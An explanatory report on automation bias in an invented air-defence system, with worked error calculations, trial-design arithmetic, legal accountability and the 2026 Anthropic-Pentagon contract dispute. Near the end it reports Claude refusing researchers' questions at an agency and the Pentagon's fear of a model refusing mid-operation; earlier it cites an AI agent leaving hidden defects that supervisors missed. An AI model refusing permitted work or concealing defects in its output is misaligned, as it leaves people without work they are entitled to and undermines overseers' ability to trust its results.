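Pesapane and colleagues tested how AI explanations affect radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw the AI's opinion first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent) where the researchers had made it wrong. When they had to form their own view first, they abandoned a correct view for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 percent). When the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its judgement, both rates fell to about 17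 percent, according to Human-AI Coevolution, a website that collects such research.

The 33.9 percent figure casts some doubt on the routine in which an operator checks the flight schedule before she reads the aid's label, because forming a view first did little to protect the radiologists. But the schedule gives the operator separate evidence, whereas the radiologists could only look at the same image again.

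Explanations of an AI's output don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A highlighted patch on a mammogram is quick to check, but an operator with twenty seconds would struggle to check a paragraph about why a track might be hostile. In *From Text to Trust*, analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance when they predicted incomes and reoffending.

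Designers can also interrupt the operator before she accepts an answer, for instance by hiding the AI's advice until she has committed to her own. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, but that three versions failed when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers forced users to pause only when their trust in the AI was high, which reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was low, the screen showed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared. The delay did not lead people to accept more good advice, and in air defence it would have used up half the available time.

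### The experiment nobody has run

None of these trials compared a course with a display, so each answers only half of the question. The cues helped trained doctors, but they might have helped untrained doctors just as much. A factorial experiment would answer this by randomly assigning people to the course, the display, both or neither.

One education trial came fairly close. The AEA RCT Registry, an economists' register of randomised trials, lists an experiment with 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, which ended in August 2026. Its organisers assigned 24 classes to four groups, with or without generative AI and with or without a taught procedure for evaluating advice. Students had four weekly sessions of 45 minutes, and the organisers tested whether students retained the procedure after the support was withdrawn. But every student with AI had the same kind of access, so we cannot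 use the trial to compare training with a better display.

For the air-defence crew, suppose untrained operators with the present display follow 18 percent of wrong labels, close to the civilians' rate in the West Point study. Suppose also that either a course or a new display alone would halve that rate. Nobody knows what the rate would be with both, which is the entry in the bottom right corner of the table.

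| Wrong labels followed | Present display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 18% | 9% |
| Course | 9% | ? |

If the rate of wrong reliance with both the course and the good display is 9 percent, the course adds nothing to the display, and the school can use those hours to teach other skills. If the rate is 4.5 percent, each remedy halves the wrong reliance that remains after the other, and the force should pay for both. The rate could be even lower, perhaps because only trained operators understand the new warning. It could also be higher than 9 percent, if the course made operators so confident in their own checks that they stopped reading the warnings.

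The experimenters would need to count how often operators in all four groups reject correct labels. They should include attacking aircraft that the aid labels friendly, because instruction has reduced errors of omission the least. They should also test the operators again after six months, when the operators may have forgotten some of the course.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. By the usual statistical standards, telling 4.5 percent from 9 percent takes about 480 wrong labels in each group. At the aid's real error rate, an operator would see 12 wrong labels in 400 tracks, so each group would need 40 operators and the whole trial 160. In practice it would need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The experimenters could use fewer operators by planting extra errors, but that would probably make the operators more watchful than at a real console.

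## How much risk can be left to the operator? A worked calculation

Until somebody runs such a trial, a programme manager still has to decide how many of the aid's errors to leave to the crew. She can get a rough answer from one line of arithmetic:

uncorrected errors = cases × the system's error rate × (1 − the catch rate)

The answer is only as good as the inputs. For the air-defence crew, they come from these places:

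| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks in a season | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Aid's error rate | 4%, or 1% after a redesign | Assumed (the aid described earlier mislabels about 3%) |
| Wrong labels that untrained operators follow | 18.2% | Borrowed from the civilians in the West Point study |
| Wrong labels that trained operators follow | 8.3% | Borrowed from the cadets in the same study |

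Treating the cadets as "trained" and the civilians as "untrained" is a further assumption, because the two groups in Kahn and colleagues' study differed in many ways besides training. Subtracting the misses from 100 percent gives catch rates of 81.8 percent for untrained operators and 91.7 percent for trained ones. These rates overstate how well both groups catch errors, because the study did not count people who had already made the same mistake as the AI.

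| Aid's error rate | Wrong labels | Left by untrained operators | Left by trained operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 73 | 33 |
| 1.8% | 180 | 33 | 15 |
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 8 |

The middle row shows that untrained operators with an aid that errs 1.8 percent of the time leave as many errors as trained operators with an aid that errs 4 percent of the time. A manager could therefore pay for either training or a redesign to get that improvement, whichever was cheaper. If the developer can reduce the error rate to 1 percent, the redesign alone leaves 18 errors, compared with 33 for training alone.

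The borrowed rates are imprecise, even if the formula is correct. Across the rates' 95 percent confidence intervals, trained operators with the 4 percent aid would leave between 18 and 48 errors, and untrained operators between 60 and 85.

By this calculation, enough training can replace any amount of design, but only if the catch rate stays the same when the tracks get harder, the errors get rarer or the crew gets busier.

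### Tracks that are hard for both

The West Point rates come from rounds in which people could check each aircraft against a guide, but for some tracks at the airfield the operator has nothing to check. Suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong labels fall on friendly aircraft that are silent, outside the return corridor and missing from the flight schedule. The aid has little information about these tracks, and the operator has hardly any more.

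Medicine has the same problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast-screening research in which the lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. It proposes a paired-error audit, in which a hospital compares the clinician's errors with the model's on the same cases. This audit works only if someone can establish the right answer for each case, and in air defence that may not be possible until the aircraft lands.

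For the hard tracks, we assume that operators follow 55 percent of wrong labels whether or not they have taken the course. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists got close to that share of mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion.

| Wrong labels | Number | Left by untrained operators | Left by trained operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| On easier tracks | 300 | 55 | 25 |
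| On hard tracks | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 400 | 110 | 80 |

Trained operators now leave 80 errors instead of 33, so the course cuts the total by about a quarter, compared with more than half when calculated with the simple formula. More of the same course would not help much, because 55 errors would remain even if crews learned to catch every error on the easier tracks. If the developer removed the 100 errors on the hard tracks, 25 would remain.

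The 55 percent figure may be too pessimistic. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which an AI had falsely flagged. For the falsely flagged scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Experts can sometimes resist bad advice, although thirty readings per group is a small sample.

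The overlap between two checkers' errors can also be described by a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always fail together. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured this for people and four AI models trying to spot synthetic legal evidence among 999 images. The correlation between people and each model was between 0.26 and 0.34, which the study calls weak.

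A weak correlation matters a great deal when errors are rare. If the aid is wrong with probability *p*, an operator working alone is wrong with probability *q*, and the correlation is *r*, then

probability that both are wrong = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

This comparison sets *p* at 4 percent and *q* at 8.3 percent. With no correlation, both are wrong on 33 of the 10,000 tracks. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 195. Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on legal images holds for radar tracks, so 195 illustrates the possible scale of the problem and is not a forecast.

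The four models were much more alike, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. If a programme bought a second aid that also erred 4 percent of the time, the two would share between 269 and 339 of the 400 errors, compared with 16 if they failed independently. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a second source of evidence, such as a radio call.

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a person will fail at a task, adjusting for conditions such as stress and time pressure. Unlike most of this work, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) concentrates on the correlation between human and machine failures. Its case is a person who examines X-ray films for cancer with the help of a computer.

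Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants gives analysts a rough rule for people who check each other. Under what it calls high dependence, once one person has failed, the chance that the next one also fails is (1 + *q*)/2. For a *q* of 8.3 percent, that comes to 54 percent, or about 217 errors at the airfield. Analysts have to choose the level of dependence by judgement, and that choice affects the result more than any other input.

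An operator who accepts a wrong label because they share the system's blind spot can look lazy. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People’s Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, warn that the word "over-reliance" can lead organisations to training or procedures that do not address all the causes. Training in scepticism will not help an operator who has no evidence for doubting the label.

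### When wrong labels are rare

The AI in the West Point study was wrong about half the time, while the one at the airfield is wrong on one track in 25. People tend to miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rarer, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and professionals showed the same shift as novices. Their ability to tell targets from clutter did not reliably decline.

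The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured dramatic results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. If the cadets' rate rose by the same factor, trained operators would follow 33 percent of wrong labels and leave 133 errors instead of 33. Doubting a label is a different task from searching an image, so a manager should treat 133 as a stress test.

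*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises work in which researchers tried seven obvious remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every trial, presumably because most answers confirmed that nothing was there. A simulator that displays "correct" after each routine track might produce the same effect in operators.

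A visible mistake doesn't keep people alert for long either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes failed openly and sometimes left a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an open failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the effect suggestive.

Some of this inattention may be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task in which a full check takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of the drafts contain an error. The study tested an AI reviewer, not people. In 96 percent of reviews, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two somewhere between error rates of 2 and 5 percent. At the airfield, an error can kill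 a friendly pilot, so the threshold should be far lower. But an operator with a queue of tracks may still act as if saving time mattered more.

Better aids also weaken the case for keeping crews skilled. In the simple calculation, training prevents about 40 errors a season with the 4 percent aid but only about 10 with the 1 percent aid. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how an organisation responds to that incentive. In their illustration, the organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 percent for the one with the worst. The organisation with the best checker then stops routine practice, and when its checker first fails, the organisation detects 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent for an organisation with a less informative checker.

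Gan and Gan chose the numbers behind those percentages, but the problem is familiar enough that regulators have set minimum amounts of practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An air-defence force could similarly require shifts with the aid switched off. It could not wait for a failure before retraining its crews, because they would keep losing skill until the training took effect. If that takes four months and crews lose 10 percent of their skill each month, then by Gan and Gan's formula the force must start with 37 percent more skill than the minimum it needs.

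### Correct labels that the crew rejects

The basic formula leaves out half of the operator's possible mistakes. A fuller version includes the share of correct labels she rejects:

total harm = cases × [*e* × *m* × *A* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *B*]

Here *e* is the aid's error rate, *m* is the share of wrong labels the operator follows, and *r* is the share of correct labels she rejects. *A* is the harm from following a wrong label, and *B* is the harm from rejecting a correct one.

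At a 4 percent error rate, the aid gives 9,600 correct labels a season. The course prevents about 40 uncorrected errors. If it also makes operators reject an extra 0.41 percent of correct labels, it causes about 40 new mistakes, which cancel the benefit when both kinds of error are weighted equally. An examiner therefore has to measure rejections to within a fraction of a percentage point to know whether the course helped. *r* cannot be estimated from the West Point figures because their count of rejected advice is unreliable.

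The result depends on how much weight each error gets. If following a wrong label is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the course does more good than harm until it causes an extra 4.1 percent of rejections. A commander who expects one damaged jet a week and no attackers might accept that many rejections, but one who expects a missile raid would not, because each rejected "hostile" label could be a missile that the crew lets through.

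A force may sometimes choose to reject more labels to improve detection. In Gan and Gan's illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent at the moment the checker fails. A crew could work that way for an hour after losing the aid, but over a whole season the 15-percentage-point rise would mean about 1,440 extra rejections of correct labels.

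### Minutes per target

A catch rate also applies only if reviewers have time to check each target. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have 14,400 minutes in total, and the time they can spend on each target depends on how quickly targets arrive.

| Pace | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 342 targets a day | 42 |
| 1,000 targets a day | 14.4 |
| 5,000 targets a day | 2.9 |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 1.2 |

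The two slowest paces come from the war with Iran. One is the average over 38 days, calculated from the total in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and the other is the pace on the first day, from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The team of twenty comes from earlier army exercises with Maven, and nobody has published how many people reviewed targets during the war. The 5,000 is a claim by US officials about what the system can do. *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, published by Hvylya, reports it from an extract of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The hourly figure is an army goal that the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency described, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

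These are also upper limits, because they allow no time for breaks, handovers or a second opinion. If two people must review each target independently, the time each has at 5,000 targets a day falls to about a minute and a half.

Uncorrected errors grow much faster than targets once the reviewers run out of time. This calculation assumes that a proper check takes 15 minutes, that 4 percent of targets are wrong and that reviewers catch errors at the cadets' rate. The twenty reviewers can check 960 targets a day. At 1,000 targets, they leave about 5 errors. At 5,000, they check fewer than one target in five and leave about 165 errors, more than thirty times as many.

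The reviewers could catch more errors by first checking the targets in which the system has the least confidence, but only if those are the targets it tends to get wrong. They could also do worse by approving everything quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, repeats one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." A commander who wants the catch rate of a 15-minute check has to hire more reviewers or settle for fewer targets.

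### How many trials count as proof

Testers could replace the borrowed rates with measured ones, but they would need many trials to show that a failure rate is low. A trial here is one track that a crew handles from first sight to final decision, and a failure is a wrong final decision. If a crew completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below *p* when (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05.

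| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Team fails on fewer than 1% of tracks | 299 |
| Team fails on fewer than 0.1% of tracks | 2,995 |
| Team fails on fewer than one track in a million | About 3 million |

A good team can easily fail such a test. A team that leaves 33 errors in 10,000 tracks has an error rate well below 1 percent, yet it has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure in 473 trials instead.

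Passing the test can also be misleading. Among 299 ordinary tracks, the aid that mislabels 4 percent of tracks would produce about 12 wrong labels, only about three of them on hard tracks. Testers who care about hard tracks need a separate sample of them. The trials must also be independent, so they can't all be decisions made by one crew on a single evening.

Even an honestly reported test result may be too optimistic. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, argue that data-driven systems necessarily perform worse in real use than in tests, because any dataset covers only a finite part of the world. This may not hold for a test that deliberately includes a larger share of hard cases than real use would, but it is a fair warning about ordinary tests.

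The bottom row of the table limits what a programme can leave to the operator. At twenty seconds a track, three million trials would occupy a console continuously for almost two years. If a hazard is so serious that its chance must be kept to around one in a million, nobody can show that crews are reliable enough to provide that protection on their own. Most of the protection has to come from the design, where engineers can sometimes prove that a launch is impossible under stated conditions.

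Showing that a training course works takes less testing. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 18.2 to 8.3 percent in the share of wrong labels that operators follow, an experimenter needs about 183 wrong labels in each group. That means about 4,575 tracks per group if the aid mislabels 4 percent of them, and 18,300 if it mislabels 1 percent. If each operator sees 12 wrong labels and her decisions are slightly correlated (0.1), the experimenter needs about 384 wrong labels, or 32 operators, per group.

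Supporters of early fielding can fairly point out that a season of operations supplies 10,000 tracks, more than most test budgets could. But an error on one of those tracks may kill somebody, and the crew may never learn what a destroyed track really was, so the errors that did no harm are the easiest to count.

### Who gets each hazard

These calculations suggest that design should handle hazards for which the operator lacks evidence or time, and those that need a lower failure rate than testers can demonstrate. Training can cover a hazard if there is a visible cue, enough time to act on it and a measured catch rate. If the catch rate is unknown, the programme should measure it before relying on the crew.

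Matching the remedy to the cause matters as much as choosing the right department. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) does this for reviewers in the nuclear industry, for instance by pairing fading skill with periodic reviews without AI, and overconfidence in the AI's output with an early statement of its limits. Each decision also needs an event that reopens it. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps checks its AI-assisted targeting every 90 days, according to AFCEA, a US defence association.

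The assignments below are for the invented air-defence system. The last column shows where supporters of the four positions would probably disagree.

| Hazard | Assigned to | Reason | Evidence required | Reopen when | Who would differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent friendly aircraft in the return corridor, labelled hostile | Design: show "unknown" | The rule works whatever the crew knows | Replayed silent tracks, none labelled hostile in the corridor | The corridor moves or an enemy uses it | Operators first: standing order and drills. Early fielding: add the rule in the first update |
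| Silent friendly aircraft outside the corridor but on the schedule | Training: fixed schedule check | The crew has separate evidence and time to use it | A trained group beats an untrained one, with rejected correct labels counted | An update changes the labels, or refresher scores fall | Design first: have the software match the schedule and sound an alarm |
| Silent friendly aircraft outside the corridor and off the schedule | Design: launch lock until a second identification | The crew knows little more than the aid | 299 such tracks without a wrongful launch | A loss or near miss | Operators first: let expert crews override the lock |
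| Wrong label on an aircraft that answers the IFF query | Design: retrain the model | An instructor has no cue to teach | Separate error rate on new tracks | The error rate drifts | Early fielding: collect the errors in use |
| Attacker labelled friendly | Testing, before crews rely on the label | Instruction has done least for errors of omission | Planted attackers in ordinary raids, with misses counted | An attacker gets through unnoticed | Design first: add a second sensor now. Early fielding: accept the unknown if the airfield has no other defence |
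| More tracks than the crew can check | Design: cap on tracks per console | Training cannot add seconds | Timed raids at the heaviest expected load | Traffic exceeds the tested load | Operators first: leave the cap to the commander |
| Aid fails and the crew has lost its manual skill | Training: regular shifts without the aid | Manual skill fades without practice | Quarterly catch rate with the aid off | A crew misses its minimum shifts | Joint testing: also switch the aid off without warning in mid-raid |
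| Update moves the errors to other tracks | Testing: compare versions, then retest crews | Old lessons may point to the wrong tracks | Both versions on the same tracks, and a crew trial if labels change | Every update, and every 90 days | Early fielding: release first and monitor. Joint testing: no release before the crew trial |

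## Who answers when the team fails

That table assigns safety work before an accident. Afterwards, an inquiry has to decide who must explain the loss, and sometimes who pays for it or goes to prison. It seems fair for people to answer for what they could control. At the airfield, the developer chose the training data and the programme manager set the requirements, but the operator had twenty seconds at the console.

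### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person nearest the machine, even if other people had more control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is held responsible for a system they could barely control. In a car, the crumple zone is the front section that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest operator, and this can happen by accident or on purpose.

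One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant. A relief valve was stuck open, but operators thought it had shut because a light on their panel had gone out. The light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to shut the valve. Many early accounts blamed the operators. The airfield's two-label display could mislead a crew in a similar way.

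The phrase "human in the loop" encourages this kind of blame because it suggests that a person can always overrule the machine. In practice, control is spread across several people and organisations, according to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. Oliverio reports a similar concern from witnesses at the congressional hearing in September 2026, who worried that AI can shape the targeting decisions leading to a strike while one person stays formally responsible for the final one.

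But an operator with little control may still have been careless. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, and so could Uber by designing the car differently.

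Armed forces have a particular reason to insist that somebody answers for failures, because they give people authority to kill. An officer at the African Lion exercise told CBS News, "We can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer." If crews could always blame the aid, they would have less reason to check it.

Experiments partly support this worry. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots, accountability imposed by the researchers made no clear difference, but pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often. So there is a better case for holding operators accountable for checking, which they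 can control, than for punishing them for every bad outcome.

Blame also affects what a developer does before an accident. Suppose the rule for the return corridor costs $200,000, and leaving it out creates a 5 percent chance of losing a $60 million jet. Even ignoring the pilot's life, the expected loss is $3 million, so the rule is well worth its cost. But a developer that cares only about money will add the rule at its own expense only if it expects to bear more than about 7 percent of the loss. If every inquiry blames only the operator, the developer bears none of the loss and has no financial reason to add the rule.

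Crews who fear punishment may hide near misses that testers need to know about. US aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. An air force could offer its missile crews similar protection and still punish recklessness.

Another remedy is to give more control to the person who will be blamed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. The operator at the airfield had 20 seconds and still made the mistake, so a minimum time is not enough without better information.

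### Operators and commanders

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and information they have. A targeting staff with a week to prepare can do far more than a crew with twenty seconds. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

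A war crime generally requires intent, though some courts accept recklessness, so an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for an attacker will rarely have committed one. If she mistakenly shoots down a friendly jet, her case falls mainly under her own force's disciplinary law. In the US forces, even negligent dereliction of duty is an offence.

Convictions are far from certain. In 1994 two US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only one officer, who had led a team of controllers on a radar aircraft, and the military jury acquitted him.

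Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. The doctrine fits AI errors poorly because the aid cannot commit a crime, and if the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. But commanders are still answerable for their own orders. A commander who knew about the aid's fault and still told crews to fire on silent tracks without checking would bear far more responsibility than the operator.

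### States

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. This avoids the problem of divided control, because the developer's choices and the operator's mistake both become the state's concern.

Enforcing that responsibility is harder. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody acted with criminal intent.

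States also have a duty before they use a weapon. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

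A legal reviewer depends on the testers. If their report gives only the aid's overall accuracy of 97 percent, she cannot know that it mislabels 40 percent of silent aircraft. The aid's label largely determines what the crew shoots at, but some lawyers might argue that the aid needs no review because it is not a weapon. Frequent retraining may also introduce errors that the original reviewer never considered.

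### Developers

In the United States, state law decides most claims over dangerous products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of that law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. MIL-STD-882 similarly ranks design changes above warnings.

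A Massachusetts court applied this principle in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), where a refuse worker had lost a foot in a truck's compacting machinery. The court held that a manufacturer cannot always escape liability by warning of a danger that a slight design change would have removed. Not every state follows this rule, and some courts have relied on an older version of the *Restatement*, under which a product with an adequate warning is not defective if it is safe when people follow the warning.

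Military contractors have much more protection because of *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the co-pilot could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

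- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court included the third condition because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide what they knew.

Other rules also protect the government and its suppliers. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members and their families have generally been unable to sue the government over injuries arising from service. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies involved in building AEGIS, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the deaths arose from combat. A year later, in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft*, a federal court dismissed a suit by the families of US Marines killed by an American missile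 in the Gulf War.

In US military cases, the developer often has the most control over a design fault but faces the least risk from victims' lawsuits. It still risks a fraud case if it lies about its test results, and it may lose its next contract if it delivers a poor product.

### Three versions of the lost jet

Suppose the developer had told the programme manager about the silent aircraft, but the manager decided that the corridor rule was too expensive and added one slide to the training course instead. Two months later, the operator forgot the slide and fired. It is fair to ask her why, but the manager and the official who accepted the risk had much more control. A civil manufacturer might not be able to use the slide as an excuse. The military developer could probably escape liability, because it had disclosed the danger and built what the government approved. Only the force's own investigators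 are then likely to hold the officials to account, and they may be reluctant to if Ding is right about accident boards.

If nobody knew of the fault because testers never reported the aid's accuracy on silent aircraft separately, the operator has a much better excuse, and the test agency has to explain why it overlooked such a small sample. Courts have generally read the third *Boyle* condition to cover only dangers the contractor actually knew about, so the rule discourages a developer from hiding a fault but gives it little reason to look for one. The developer may still fail the first condition if the specification set an accuracy target but left the choice of training data to the developer, because a court might find that the government never approved the feature that failed.

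In the last version, the developer has added a clear warning beside each silent track, the school has drilled the crew on it, and the operator has a full minute to decide. She confirms the label without looking at the warning. Four in ten labels on such tracks are wrong, so she cannot plausibly dismiss the warning as a nuisance. She had the evidence and the time to consider it, and she should answer for failing to do so.

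Even then, investigators should ask whether other operators would have done the same. The psychologist James Reason recommends this "substitution test", and a joint test could provide the data for it. If one trained operator in a hundred ignores the warning, the problem probably lies with her, but if half of them do, the programme relied on a safeguard that did not work.

### How contracts move responsibility

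A buyer can settle much of this in advance, during procurement. A research report by the Stockholm think tank SIPRI treats procurement as the point where states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the report on its website.

| Contract term | Effect on responsibility | At the airfield |
|---|---|---|
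| Acceptance test | Once the buyer accepts the system, it takes on most faults that it could have found | Require a separate pass mark for silent friendly aircraft |
| Disclosure of limits | The developer answers for what it hides, and the buyer for ignoring what it learns | State that the test set held only eleven such aircraft |
| Duty to train | Whoever promises the course answers for gaps in it | The developer supplies mislabelled tracks, and the force certifies crews |
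| Use restriction | The buyer answers for use outside the agreed limits | Forbid firing on a silent track on the strength of the label alone |

A weak acceptance test misses faults and also transfers risk to the buyer. The standard inspection clause in US government supply contracts makes acceptance final, with exceptions that include fraud and latent defects, meaning defects that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. If testers could have found the aid's fault by sorting their own results, the developer can argue that it was not latent and that the government must now pay to fix it.

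ARI wants Congress to require more disclosure because it sees brittleness as a design problem rather than an operator problem. Developers would have to pass a certification before winning a contract and supply a standard document listing known failures, suitable uses and representative training data. But a list of known failures would have omitted the silent aircraft unless the developer had looked for them, so the contract should also specify what to test.

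### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Use restrictions became the subject of a major legal dispute in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted a promise that the military would not use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

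On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from the department's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic was, in effect, claiming a say in how its customer used the product. Such limits can be part of safety work. If a developer knows that nobody has tested its model for a task, a contract can stop the customer from leaving operators to discover the failures. Anthropic also objects to the punishment, arguing in its petition of 13 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the appeals court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

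The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that refuses military work. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker (*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those limits are broader than the two limits that other reports describe. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Commanders have another reason to object, because they would have to answer for the failed operation and the company might not.

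On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington court also found that the order was issued because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

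Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break the company's terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

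That reasoning is awkward for developers, because if training gives a company lasting influence over what a model does in the field, the company cannot easily claim that the operator is responsible for everything after delivery. The ruling may also discourage other suppliers from writing safety limits into their contracts. Whoever wins, a model that can refuse requests needs to be tested for refusals, and its crew needs to practice handling them, because one may occur in the middle of a raid.

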